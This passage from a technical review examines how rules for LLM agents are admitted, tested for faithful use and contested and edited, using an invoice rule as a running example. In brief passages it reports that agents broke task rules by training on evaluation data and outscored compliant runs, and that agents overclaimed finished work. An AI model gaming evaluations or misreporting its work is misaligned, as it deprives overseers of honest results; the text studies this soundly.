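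The two guardrails can block a patch regardless of its score. One blocks patches that would permit a prohibited action or weaken an obligation, and the other blocks patches whose effects are too uncertain or too widespread. Patches that pass then go through a canary test, which tries them in a sandbox where mistakes have no outside effect. ANNEAL runs up to eight trials and requires a score of at least 80%. Even if all eight trials succeed, the true failure rate could still be 31%.

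When ANNEAL commits a patch, it stores the edit that would reverse it. It then keeps a trust score, (successes + 2) / (successes + failures + 3), and rolls the patch back if the score is below 0.3 over ten tasks. A rollback therefore requires at least nine failures out of ten. A company that uses a rule to approve payments would want to intervene much sooner.

Hakim and colleagues tested whether ANNEAL's patches stop a failure from recurring. They made flight bookings fail by changing the booking tool's interface, then introduced the same fault in six later tasks. After one patch, ANNEAL had no further such failures in any of three runs. ReAct, which works through a task step by step, and Reflexion, which also writes reflections on past attempts, hit the fault in every later task, although both found ways to finish. In a similar test with online orders, the fault recurred in none of ANNEAL's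 later tasks, 83% of ReAct's and 72% of Reflexion's.

The ranking was different on ordinary shopping tasks, where Reflexion completed 98.7%, ANNEAL 94.7% and ReAct 78.7%. ANNEAL's advantage was in removing repeated faults, and the recurrence tests used faults that the researchers had injected.

These results provide little evidence of how well the admission checks work. In the main runs, ANNEAL accepted every patch and rolled none back, and switching off both guardrails did not change the success rate. A separate test with eight artificial patches produced the right decision each time, which is encouraging, but the sample is very small.

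In another test, six orders needed a change in how the agent proved its identity. ANNEAL referred every proposed change to a person and completed none of the orders when all checks were on, but it made the change once and completed all six when they were off. Referring a security change to a person is sensible, but a company that adopts such checks needs someone available to respond to the referrals.

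### Shared blind spots and faulty verifiers

A model that lacks information about domestic branches may write R17 without an exception for them. If the same model writes the falsification probes, it may also leave out suppliers with a domestic branch. R17 would then pass because no probe tests the missing exception. Stored invoices can reveal the omission only if such a supplier has already sent one.

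Cheng and colleagues show that adding tests may not help if the tests make the same mistakes. Suppose two tests each pass 20% of harmful rules. If their mistakes are independent, only 4% of harmful rules pass both, but if their mistakes are the same, 20% still do. A clerk who deals with foreign suppliers may make different mistakes from the model, so five probes from the clerk could add more protection than another 50 from the model.

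The verifier can also be wrong. FGSE excludes probes that the verifier cannot score consistently, but this does not catch a verifier that makes the same mistake every time. If the register still lists a branch that has closed, a clerk who relies on it may record the wrong decision, and the test will penalise a correct rule. Established benchmarks have similar faults. Zhao and colleagues used a corrected version of τ²-bench, a test of tool use, because the original had inconsistencies among its instructions, expected actions, policies and databases.

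Language models are a poor substitute for an executable verifier. In FGSE, using a model's judgement instead raised harmful updates from 3.6% to 9.4%.

### Trying many rules on one test set

A weak rule can also pass by luck. Suppose a rule's true failure rate on falsification probes is 20%, twice the company's limit. It still has about a 10% chance of failing no more than two of 25 probes. If a model proposes ten such rules and the company tests each on fresh probes, there is about a 64% chance that at least one will pass.

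Reusing the same probes causes another problem. Each rejection reveals something about which invoices a rule must get right, so after enough rounds the model can write a rule that fits those 25 invoices and little else, even without seeing them directly.

Tang and colleagues give two remedies, which are to keep the final probes out of all drafting and narrowing, and to adjust the confidence bound to account for every rule that could have reached the final test. With ten possible rules, the company could divide the 5% error allowance by ten, which would raise the bound for a clean result on 25 probes from 11% to 19%.

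*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* takes the first approach. Its agent can request a test on a reserved set of tasks only once per session, after it has found an edit worth keeping. For R17, the company could add to the "Test results" field the number of earlier drafts and whether any were tested on the same invoices. A reader needs to know how many attempts came before the "one failure in 25" result to judge it properly.

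### Rules that pass separately and clash together

A rule may pass on the cases it was written for but cause harm when the agent uses it elsewhere. To isolate this effect, Cheng and colleagues changed only which tasks received each rule, keeping the rules, the admission decisions and the agent's answers the same. The average score was 0.775 with no new rules. It rose to 0.816 when each rule applied only to its own type of task, but fell to 0.713 when every rule applied to every task. Passing an admission test therefore supports using a rule only on the types of task the test covered.

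Two rules with the right scope can still clash. Suppose the company also proposes R31, which skips the bank-account check for any invoice that has passed the tax check. R31 may be reasonable on its own, because only suppliers with a valid domestic tax number can pass the tax check. R17 is also safe on its own, because foreign suppliers must still pass the bank-account check. With both rules in place, an invoice from a foreign supplier could go through without a tax number or a bank-account check.

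ANNEAL looks for conflicts by giving each patch a key based on what it edits. If a new patch contradicts an earlier one with the same key, ANNEAL replaces the earlier patch only if the new one's trust score is high enough, and otherwise asks a person. R17 and R31 change different checks, so they could have different keys, and ANNEAL could miss a conflict between them. Hakim and colleagues also tested combinations of two or three patches directly. The agent completed all 30 test tasks both before and after the patches, although so few patches have little chance to conflict.

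Testing each new rule together with all the rules already in force would catch more of these problems. For R31, the company should also rerun the probes it used for R17, which it can do if it kept them in R17's record. Rerunning them would reveal the clash only if one of them was a foreign invoice with a suspicious bank account.

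## Checking that an admitted rule is sound and is followed

Suppose the company has admitted the narrowed R17, which excludes suppliers with a domestic branch, and put it in the agent's prompt. R17 may still be unsuitable for a particular invoice, or the agent may read the rule and then decide on other grounds. The outcome may reveal neither problem, because an agent can accept a valid invoice for bad reasons. The company therefore needs a separate check for each problem.

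### Opening the case behind a rule

The preprint *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, a memory system that lets an agent look up the origin of a lesson during a task. A language model writes up to three lessons from each past run. Each lesson states what to do, when it applies and which run it came from, and links to the raw trace and a summary of why that run succeeded or failed. The agent starts each new task with every lesson in its prompt. The prompt also includes instructions to open the source if a lesson lacks a necessary detail, conflicts with another lesson or comes from a failed run, and to look again whenever an action fails.

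Suppose an invoice arrives for goods from a Danish firm. The register lists a Danish address and no domestic branch, and the invoice has no domestic tax number, so R17 applies. If the agent opens the traces of F1, F2 and F3, it can see that those suppliers all billed the company directly. But the new invoice names a domestic distributor as the seller, and the distributor may have to quote a tax number. The old traces don't show whether it must, but they give the agent a reason to ask the clerk.

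To find out how lessons cause failures, Lee and colleagues collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved in all three runs without memory. The cases came from WikiTrace, a version of WikiTrace without links, and three earlier memory methods. A language model compared each failed run with a successful one, found the first step where they diverged, and chose a cause for the failure.

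| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 | It said a task ended once an object lay beside a lit lamp, but the agent had to be holding the object |
| The lesson did not cover this task | 41 | A lesson about replying to texts led the agent to send a message nobody had asked for |
| The agent misused a sound lesson | 45 | It read a limit on changing the items in an order as permission to change the address repeatedly |
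| The agent passed over a better lesson | 28 | It ignored advice to read every page of a list, and missed a contact |
| No link to any lesson | 171 | It added money to a payment account without being asked |

So in 52% of the cases, the agent had followed a lesson that misled it or kept it from following a better one. The judge relied on the agents' written reasoning, so it may have blamed lessons an agent mentioned but did not act on, or missed lessons an agent used without mentioning them.

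The links helped with the problems a source trace can expose. Wrong lessons and lessons applied outside their scope caused 13 failures in WikiTrace, compared with 26 in the version without links. Misused lessons rose from two to six with the links. That is too few to mean much, but a trace doesn't stop an agent from misreading a rule.

### Gain, regression and ordinary variation

An average score can hide these failures if memory helps with other tasks. Lee and colleagues therefore measure the two effects separately. Let B be the agent's majority result over three runs of a task without memory, and M its result on one run with memory, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

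Gain = P(M = 1 | B = 0)

Regression = P(M = 0 | B = 1)

Suppose that without R17 the agent usually gets 20 invoices wrong and 80 right. With R17, it gets 15 of those 20 right and four of the 80 wrong. The gain is 75% and the regression is 5%.

Lee and colleagues tested WikiTrace on eight sets of tasks, including household chores, science experiments, crafting and shopping.

| Version | Average score | Gain above reruns without memory | Regression |
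|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 79.5 | – | 9.7% (reruns) |
| Lessons alone | 87.0 | 27 points | 6.5% |
| Lessons with links | 90.2 | 35 points | 4.5% |

The 9.7% comes from running the agent three more times without memory. It failed that often on tasks it usually solved because its runs vary. Both versions with lessons failed less often, so the lessons made the agent more reliable on these tasks, even though particular lessons caused failures. If the company measured R17's regression but didn't also rerun the agent without R17, it would blame the rule for ordinary variation.

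Reading the evidence may not explain all of the links' 3.2-point advantage. The agents decided when to open a source, and in the text-based games they opened one in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Even in runs where they opened none, they outscored the version without links by 0.6 to 12.4 points. They also reported using fewer lessons in these runs. The version without links had no instruction to check sources, so the instruction may have made agents more selective.

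Opening a source seemed to help most when the agent had already run into a problem. WikiTrace then led the version without links by 10.4 points, compared with 3.7 points when the agent opened a source without having run into one. This is only an association, because the agents chose when to open sources.

R17 deserves extra care because it is based entirely on failures. When Lee and colleagues used only lessons from failed runs, regression was 9.3% on crafting tasks and 9.4% on science tasks without links, and 7.1% and 8.9% with them. Lessons from failed runs still produced higher scores than lessons from successful ones, and using both worked best. WikiTrace recorded only whether each run had succeeded and had nothing like the clerk's corrections.

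The extra reading increased the cost per task by 17%. With a second language model, the links gave a smaller advantage, 92.7 against 90.9, on three of the eight sets of tasks. WikiTrace also puts every lesson in the prompt, which becomes impractical as the store grows, so a larger store would need a way to find the relevant lessons.

### Citation checks in a deployed assistant

At least one widely available coding assistant already checks citations. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes memories that state a fact about a software project and cite the lines of code that support it. For example, a memory might say that three files must contain the same version number, and give the location in each. The agent is prompted to read the cited lines before using a memory, and encouraged to store a correction if the code contradicts the memory. When GitHub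 opened the feature to all paid plans as a preview in January 2026, memories expired after 28 days (GitHub, 2026). By March, GitHub had turned it on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, GitHub, 2026).

GitHub tested the check by planting false memories whose citations pointed to irrelevant or nonexistent code. It reports that the agents consistently noticed the contradictions and corrected the memories, but doesn't say how many cases it tested. The planted memories were also fairly easy to catch compared with a memory that has a genuine citation but too broad a scope.

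GitHub also ran trials with real developers, who merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memories and 83% when it did not. For code review, positive feedback was 77% with memories and 75% without. Both trials compared memory with no memory, so they don't show how much the citation check contributed.

An agent can use Copilot's citations to help judge whether a fact is still true of the code, and WikiTrace's links to help judge whether a lesson fits the events that produced it. R17 needs both checks, because tax law may have changed since the company wrote the rule.

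### Destroying the content of a lesson

Even if R17 suits an invoice, the agent may not be using it. An agent uses a rule faithfully if changing what the rule says changes the agent's behaviour. Zhao, Wang and colleagues tested this with four memory systems, 13 language models and nine benchmarks in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026).

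Some agents received raw traces of earlier successes, some received short lessons distilled from past runs, and some received both. The researchers altered the lessons by deleting the text but leaving its heading, replacing some words with noise markers, substituting bland statements on unrelated subjects, or filling the space with symbols. They also deleted the raw traces, shuffled their steps, or replaced them with traces of unrelated tasks.

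The table gives results for two of the systems. HotpotQA and MuSiQue contain questions that need facts from several documents, and ALFWorld consists of household tasks in a text-based simulation.

| System and test | Language model | Unaltered score | Lessons altered | Raw traces altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExpeL, HotpotQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 47 to 56 | Larger changes |
| ExpeL, MuSiQue | Qwen3-32B | 48 | 44 to 47 | 43 to 47 |
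| G-Memory, ALFWorld | Qwen3-235B | 78.4 | 77.6 (symbols) | 47.8 (unrelated traces) |
| G-Memory, ALFWorld | GPT-5.2 | 75.4 | Small or inconsistent changes | 47.0 (shuffled steps) |

With 100 questions, a score near 50 has a standard error of about five points, so the changes in the first two rows from altering the lessons may be due to chance. The drops of roughly 30 points on ALFWorld are much too large to be chance. The agents depended heavily on the raw traces, but replacing the lessons with symbols made almost no difference.

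Dynamic Cheatsheet, which stores reusable solutions, showed the same contrast on most of its tests, but on hard science and engineering questions, altering the lessons had about as much effect as altering the raw traces.

ReasoningBank provides the cleanest test, because its agents receive only lessons, not raw traces. Removing the lessons lowered success on all four kinds of web task. But when Zhao, Wang and colleagues replaced them with noise, unrelated statements or symbols, success changed little and sometimes rose. The agents benefited from having the lessons in the prompt, but apparently not from most of their content.

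These tests have two weaknesses. First, success is a coarse measure of behaviour. If an agent followed a lesson by taking a different route to the same answer, its score would not change. Second, in the published example, the noise left much of the text readable and did not reverse the advice, so an agent could have ignored the damaged parts and followed the rest.

### Why an agent might not use a lesson

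Zhao, Wang and colleagues propose three causes. One proposed cause is that some lessons were too vague to guide a decision, such as advice to refine a search when the results are wrong. Another is that some lessons were specific but misleading. For example, one shopping agent had a lesson against opening an order's details when the order's total was already visible. When asked for the refund on a cancelled order, the agent skipped the details and gave the wrong amount. Without lessons, it opened the order and answered correctly.

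The second proposed cause is that language models give more weight to the current task than to stored lessons. The researchers estimated how much each part of the prompt affected the output using gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. The lessons had little influence, and the record of the current task dominated the model's later layers. However, the researchers measured influence just before the agent's final action. If a lesson had changed the agent's first step, its effect would already be part of that record, so the method may underestimate the lesson's influence.

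The third cause is that a model may already know enough to do the task. This could explain why even the raw traces made little difference on MuSiQue. An agent that already knows foreign suppliers have no domestic tax number would have little use for R17.

### Comparing the two studies

Lee and colleagues traced half of the failures they studied to lessons that agents followed, while Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that agents often did not depend on their lessons. These findings can both be true, because Lee and colleagues selected tasks that had gone from reliable success to failure. An agent could ignore most lessons and still occasionally follow a bad one, as the shopping agent did.

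The lessons differed too. WikiTrace's lessons include the conditions under which they apply, and each comes from a single run. ExpeL and ReasoningBank, which appear in both studies, raised the average score by only 0.8 and 2.2 points in Lee and colleagues' tests, while WikiTrace's lessons without links raised it by 7.5. If any added text were enough to help, the gains should have been more alike, so WikiTrace's larger gain suggests that the content of its lessons did matter.

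Differences in models and tasks may also have contributed. Lee and colleagues mainly used a 2026 DeepSeek model, and their largest gains came on crafting tasks, where an agent has to learn how a particular game works. Zhao, Wang and colleagues included several question-answering tests that a model can often handle from general knowledge. But they found the same pattern in recent models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so model age is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A direct test would replace WikiTrace's lessons with unrelated text and check whether the 7.5-point gain disappears.

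### Removing and reversing R17

The company can run a similar test on R17. It needs a copy of the system that cannot make payments, and a set of invoices that meet R17's condition. It then runs the agent on the same invoices with five versions of the prompt:

1. R17 as written.
2. R17 as written, in a second batch of runs.
3. No R17.
4. R17 reversed, so that it tells the agent to reject these invoices for lacking a domestic tax number.
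5. An unrelated rule of about the same length, such as one on naming scanned files.

The rest of the prompt stays the same, and any replacement goes where R17 was. The company runs each version five times on each of 20 invoices, for a total of 100 runs per version. It records how often the agent continues to the remaining checks, as R17 requires. The invented figures below show four possible results.

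| Version | R17 is used | R17 is redundant | R17 is ignored | R17 helps only as added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 95% | 95% | 55% | 85% |
| As written, second batch | 93% | 96% | 58% | 83% |
| Removed | 55% | 94% | 57% | 55% |
| Reversed | 10% | 20% | 54% | 84% |
| Unrelated rule | 57% | 95% | 56% | 86% |

If R17 is redundant, removing it changes nothing because the agent already behaves correctly, but reversing it still has an effect. If the agent ignores R17, neither removing nor reversing it has an effect. If R17 helps only as added text, including it improves the results, but so does including a rule about file names. Removal alone would not distinguish a redundant rule from an ignored one, or a rule that helps only as added text from one the agent uses.

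The second batch shows how much the results vary when nothing has changed. If the runs behave like independent trials and the true rate is near 50%, two batches of 100 can easily differ by up to 14 points by chance. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured this kind of variation in repeated runs of coding agents on a prediction task. The typical standard deviation among identical runs was 0.0107, which was larger than the spread of 0.0095 between the average scores of different combinations of agent and language model.

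The same preprint illustrates why the company should check the agent's actions as well as its score. Five of 312 runs broke the task's rules by training on the labelled evaluation data. These runs scored 0.7855 to 0.8293, while the best run that followed the rules scored 0.7695, so ranking by score alone would have put the five rule-breaking runs first.

An agent may recognise the reversed R17 as bad policy and refuse to follow it, which would look the same as ignoring it. The company could then replace the reversed rule with a plausible alternative, such as sending these invoices to the clerk. If the agent starts doing that, it is reading the rule. If another rule in the store duplicates R17, the company has to remove both to find out whether the agent needs either.

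The test should also include invoices outside R17's condition, because an agent can apply a rule too widely. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, a shared rules file reduced one coding agent's pass rate by a third, while three other agents' pass rates changed by less than 2.5 points. The affected agent had applied an instruction about idempotency keys, which stop a repeated request from taking effect twice, to parts of the program that the task had not mentioned. Because the same file affected agents differently, the R17 test is also worth repeating whenever the company changes its language model.

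### The agent's own account

Asking the agent whether it followed R17 would be much easier, but the answer wouldn't show whether the rule affected the decision. The answer is another output generated from a prompt that contains R17, so it may mention the rule either way. If R17 is redundant, the agent would have accepted the invoice without it, yet it could still write "accepted under R17" in the record. That statement would give the wrong cause, even though the rule is real and the decision is correct.

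Agents also differ in how often they claim to have finished their work. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Codex CLI made this claim in 74 of 108 steps, and Claude Code in 18 of 180. Those figures alone don't show which agent did more of the work. Discussing a rule beforehand doesn't ensure that an agent will follow it, either. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), agents had weighed the conflict in writing in 75% of the rule violations that a language model reviewed.

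Self-reports can still help the company decide what to investigate. If the agent never mentions R17 on foreign invoices, the rule may be missing from its prompt. If it cites R17 on a domestic invoice, it may have misunderstood the condition. In both cases, the trace and the removal test provide the evidence of what happened.

### Following many rules at once

An agent may follow R17 when it is the only rule in the prompt but not when it is one of 80. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked five language models to write short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules, such as required words, forbidden words and a fixed number of paragraphs. A program checked every rule. The table gives the share of essays that followed all their rules.

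| Language model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

This is a demanding measure. If an agent follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it will follow all 80 in only 1.7% of its answers (0.95⁸⁰), so a score near zero doesn't mean that it ignores most of the rules. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) likewise found that accuracy on individual instructions held up fairly well as their number grew, while the share of answers that satisfied every instruction fell. All of Eliav's rules also applied to every essay, whereas most of the company's rules would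 be irrelevant to any particular invoice. Eliav's paper is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed.

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, measured the rate for individual rules more directly. Each rule told GPT-4o mini, a small older model, to replace one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules, but with only 18 or 19 when the words to replace were packed as densely as possible. These figures cannot be applied to invoice rules or newer models, but they show that a limit depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are.

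Kutomanov also summarises earlier work that bears on R17's place in the prompt. In IFScale, a 2025 test of 20 models, the best model followed only 68% of 500 instructions. With 150 to 200 instructions, models broke the later ones noticeably more often than the early ones. In SEQUOR, a test of 50-turn conversations, accuracy fell by more than 11% between the first turn and the last when models had a single requirement to follow, and by more than 38% when they had several. An agent that processes a whole day's invoices in one session might therefore follow R17 less reliably later in the day.

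*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Truong, Goh and colleagues, 2026) turned the written policies of 12 software projects into 823 automatic checks and tested four language models on 500 realistic tasks. The agents fixed more than 80% of the problems but violated 43.1% of the policies that applied. About half of the violations occurred before the agent prepared its final submission, so a reviewer who saw only the finished code would have missed them. The checks were imperfect, since two human reviewers accepted 87.2% of the sample they examined.

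Truong and colleagues then put each project's policies in one local file and told the agents to read it. Average compliance rose by 8.75 percentage points, from about 57% to 66%, so trouble finding the policies explained only some of the violations. The experiment did not vary the number of policies within a project, so it cannot show how many of the remaining violations came from having too many policies.

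Whether an agent follows a rule also depends on the kind of rule. In *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, reminding agents of the rules or quoting them led three of the four agents to disclose their use of AI more often. Neither got any agent to hand a task over to a person when the rules required it, although there were only nine or ten valid runs per agent. Under R17, the agent must not reject an invoice and must carry on with the other checks, so the company should measure compliance with each part separately.

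For the same reason, the company should run the removal test with its full set of rules in the prompt, and repeat the test as it adds rules. It could keep the prompt shorter by including R17 only when the register gives a foreign address. If R17 still has too little effect, the company can run it as code instead.

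## Contesting and editing a rule

Even if the agent follows R17, somebody may think it shouldn't. A system is contestable if people can challenge how it makes decisions and get it changed. Challenging a written rule starts with working out what the objection is, because "R17 is wrong" can mean several things.

### Four objections to R17

In the table, the operator means the staff who run the agent.

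| Objection | Example | Where to look in the record | Who is well placed to raise it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited failure was not a failure | F2's supplier had a domestic branch, so the agent was right to reject the invoice | The trace and the clerk's correction | The supplier, or a tax expert |
| The rule does not follow from the failure | The agent knew about the exemption but overlooked the address | The recorded explanation and any reruns that tested it | The operator, who can run more tests |
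| The rule is too broad | It exempts a domestic distributor that sells foreign goods | The condition, the scope and the list of invoices it has matched | The clerk, who knows the exceptions, or the operator, who can count the matches |
| The rule works, but the policy is unwanted | The company would rather make foreign suppliers register for tax | The approver, the date and the scope | Anyone who bears the cost of the policy |

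*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes a medical model with the second fault in the table. The model predicted that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients in its data did die less often, but probably because they received earlier and more intensive care. Their lower death rate did not mean that a hospital could safely give them less care.

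More testing can help settle most of these disputes, but not a dispute about policy. The finance director could reject R17 as a policy even if it handled every test invoice as intended. In that case, the record helps mainly by naming the person who approved the rule and can reconsider it.

Affected people often have facts that nobody else has, such as whether a supplier closed its branch last year. But a supplier cannot see the other invoices, and may not know that R17 exists unless the company names the rule in its decision. R17 only lets invoices through, and suppliers it wrongly exempts have little reason to report a mistake in their favour, so the operator has to look for those cases.

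### From a complaint to a rule in Agent Gym

Agent Gym, the Google Cloud framework that corrects an agent's output without changing the agent, has a detailed procedure for turning an expert's complaint into a rule. For F1, it would work like this:

1. The clerk opens F1, sees the agent's decision and the data behind it, and types "foreign suppliers don't have a domestic tax number".
2. A language model reads the complaint alongside the case, the existing rules and the company's rulebook, and drafts a rule. The condition can use 21 operators, such as "equals", "contains" and "is empty", joined by "and".
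3. A program checks that the draft has a valid format and matches F1. If it doesn't match, the language model broadens the condition.
4. The program runs the condition over a sample of stored cases. If it finds unintended matches, the language model narrows the condition, for instance by supplier name, amount or type of service.
5. The cycle repeats up to three times. If unintended matches remain, the clerk sees a warning.
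6. The clerk approves the rule or asks for a revision, which has to pass the same checks.

Before saving an approved rule, the program checks for duplicate identifiers, competing priorities and overlapping scopes, and backs up the whole rule base. Ordinary code enforces these checks, so the language model cannot skip them.

When several rules match a later case, Agent Gym applies its three tiers of correction in reverse order, starting with any process that stopped too early and ending with known values. It logs which rules it evaluated, which ones matched and what it changed.

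Omran and colleagues claim that this procedure guarantees a rule is correct before a person approves it, but the checks they describe cover the rule's format and condition, not the result of its correction. A draft of R17 could have the right condition but make the agent approve the invoice without the arithmetic check, and still reach the clerk without a warning. Omran and colleagues also do not explain how the check for unintended matches distinguishes them from intended ones, such as F2 and F3, which a good draft should match if they are in the sample. If the program narrowed the condition by supplier name, R17 would apply only to one Norwegian design studio.

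Another component checks the agent's decisions against the rulebook without waiting for a complaint. It reports a violation only if three separate evaluations agree. It cannot detect a bad policy in the rulebook itself, so objections to a policy still have to come from a person.

Experts can switch a rule off, or delete it after the program has made a backup. They can also approve corrections for particular kinds of case, but several stakeholders must give administrative approval for changes to the rulebook or the agent's logic. Omran and colleagues suggest that an administrator or senior manager give a second approval for some rules. The software does not yet schedule reviews, track each rule's performance or retire old rules.

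The paper offers a reference implementation in one domain, invoice processing, and reports no measured field results. It therefore gives no evidence on how often experts reject a draft, how long they take, or whether the resulting rules reduce errors.

### Narrowing R17

The admitted version of R17 lets through J1, the invoice that names a domestic distributor as the seller of goods from a Danish firm. The clerk confirms that the distributor should have quoted a tax number and objects that R17 is too broad.

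The clerk drafts version 2, which adds "and the foreign supplier is the seller named on the invoice". The company then reruns the cornerstone cases. F1, F2 and F3 came from suppliers that billed the company directly, so R17 still matches them and the agent still accepts them. The reruns should use the register entries stored in the original traces. If an auditor has since recorded a domestic branch for F2's supplier, the current register would make F2 fail for a reason unrelated to the edit.

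J1 also still passes, although the edit was supposed to stop it. R17 no longer matches J1, but R28 does. R28 tells the agent not to reject an approved distributor's invoice for imported goods over missing tax details, because the company checks those distributors' paperwork once a year. Nobody had noticed the overlap while both rules let the invoice through.

*User Driven Model Adjustment via Boolean Rule Explanations* (Daly, Mattetti and colleagues, 2022) defines two rules as conflicting if at least one case meets the conditions of both and the rules assign it different outcomes. By that definition, R28 conflicts with the ordinary tax-number check over J1. Narrowing R17 exposed this conflict, which already existed.

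A program can find such a conflict, but a person has to decide which rule to change. The head of accounts decides that a yearly check can't replace a tax number on the invoice, and changes R28 to cover only other tax details. The company reruns R28's cornerstone cases and then J1, which the agent now rejects.

| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | Foreign address, no domestic branch, no domestic tax number | The same, and the foreign supplier is the seller |
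| Cases behind it | F1, F2, F3 | F1, F2, F3, and J1 as the reason for the exception |
| Reason for change | – | A domestic distributor must quote its own tax number |
| Reruns | – | F1 to F3 still accepted, J1 rejected after the change to R28 |
| Wording and approval | Clerk, head of accounts | Clerk, head of accounts |
| In force | 14 March to 7 July 2026 | From 8 July 2026 |
| Linked change | – | R28, version 2 |

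The company needs to keep version 1 because it explains decisions made before 8 July. The link to R28 matters if anyone reverses the edit, since restoring only the old R17 would leave R28 in its new form. Restoring a backup of the whole rule base would reverse both changes, but also every unrelated edit made since.

GAM Changer, the model editor that Wang and colleagues built, saves every edit as a separate version with a time, an identifier and a note on the reason. Users can return to any earlier version and must confirm each edit before saving the model. One data scientist who tried the tool thought this history would help the auditors who review the company's models.

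### Editing a model through rules

An agent that reads R17 in its prompt sees the new wording on the next invoice. Editing a conventional model is harder because its training data may still reflect the old policy. Suppose a bank lowers the age condition for a loan from over 30 to over 26. A model trained on past decisions may keep rejecting 28-year-olds who meet every other condition.

Daly and colleagues add a layer of user-edited rules over the unchanged model. Suppose a user changes the age condition in a loan rule to include 28-year-olds. When a 28-year-old applies, the program copies the application, changes the age to one that satisfied the old rule, and runs the model on the copy. If the model now approves the loan, age was the obstacle; otherwise, something else in the application caused the refusal. They evaluated the method on benchmark data sets and assumed that users' rules never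 conflict.

AIMEE is a rule editor that changes the training data to fit the user's rules and then retrains the model (*AIMEE*, 2022). *AIMEE* (2023) reports two studies in which a total of 23 participants interpreted the rules correctly, which is easier than noticing that a rule is wrong.

In *Editable XAI*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) measured how editing affects both the user and the model. In their study, 43 university students worked with decision trees that predicted income, house prices and heart disease. One group could only read the trees, another could edit them by hand, and a third could also ask a program to adjust thresholds or rearrange the tree.

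| Measure | Read only | Edit by hand | Edit with suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' correct guesses of the model's output (house prices, tree visible) | 61.9% | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Model's accuracy on data like its original training data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| Model's accuracy on data like that behind the participants' guidelines | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Average editing time | – | 7.2 minutes | 3.4 minutes |

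The design of the experiment explains much of the 19-point drop in accuracy that hand editing appears to have caused. Chen and colleagues deliberately gave participants guidelines based on different data from the model's, so that the two would disagree. Participants moved the model towards the guidelines, so it did worse on one set of data and better on the other (though the type of editor had no statistically significant overall effect on the second accuracy measure). Whether the edits were improvements depends on which data better represent the cases the model will face.

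The gain in understanding may also partly reflect authorship, because participants who edited a tree were predicting the behaviour of something they had partly written. One explained, "I know the rule well because I created it." A manager who has to approve R17 after a language model drafts it does not have that advantage.

### Approval by habit

If a draft reads well and has passed several automatic checks, an approver may sign it without looking for faults. Being able to read the rule doesn't prevent this. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on the question. In four experiments, 3,800 online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula had either two or eight inputs, but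 the predictions were essentially the same, so the experiments could isolate the effect of presentation.

The model added $350,000 per bathroom, which made it badly overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than those who could not. The researchers suspected that the formula distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointing out the unusual apartments removed almost all of the disadvantage of seeing the formula.

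Both remedies would be easy to apply to R17. The head of accounts could decide a few sample invoices before seeing what the rule does with them, and the program could highlight unusual ones, such as J1. The evidence for both remedies is indirect, because the participants were laypeople using a price formula they could not edit.

In *RuleEdit*, Lee and Teo tested another kind of warning with 21 health professionals and students, who assessed videos of stroke patients' movements with advice from a neural network. In one condition, participants also saw a small table of rules that showed when the rules disagreed with the network. With the table, they accepted 38% of the network's wrong answers, compared with 58% without it, and 95% of its correct answers, compared with 88%. Each participant saw only four wrong answers per condition.

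Automatic suggestions can also lead people to give up their objections. In the study by Chen and colleagues, one participant wanted house age to count in the price predictions, but the program kept rejecting it and the participant decided to follow the program. Another accepted a complete rearrangement, believing the program would produce a better tree. The editor lets users limit how far a suggestion can depart from their own rules. A company could also record how often approvers reject or change drafts, since someone who has approved 200 drafts out of 200 may no longer be reading them.

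### Too many rules to read

Models become harder to read as they grow. In the apartment experiments, participants who saw the most informative display, which showed all eight inputs and their weights, were the least accurate at predicting the model's output and made the worst price estimates of their own.

Someone who reads every line may still miss a clash like the one over J1, because each rule looks sensible alone. *Interactive Visual Exploration of Rule-Based Model Logic* notes that rule sets extracted from groups of models can contain contradictory or incomplete logic even when the overall model is accurate. It proposes overview displays, filters and a search for contradictions, so an analyst can look at the suspicious rules first.

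Having fewer rules also helps. Omran and colleagues propose flagging rules that have not matched a case for a long time, merging those that overlap, and moving very common corrections into the agent. Moving a correction into the agent shortens the list but may make the correction harder to find or contest.

### Edits that harm other groups

A person who edits a rule usually has a particular case in mind. Lee and Teo found that such edits can work well for that case but badly for others. Participants adjusted rule thresholds for individual stroke patients after seeing a preview of the expected change in performance. In one condition, they also saw a map of how the edit would regroup similar cases.

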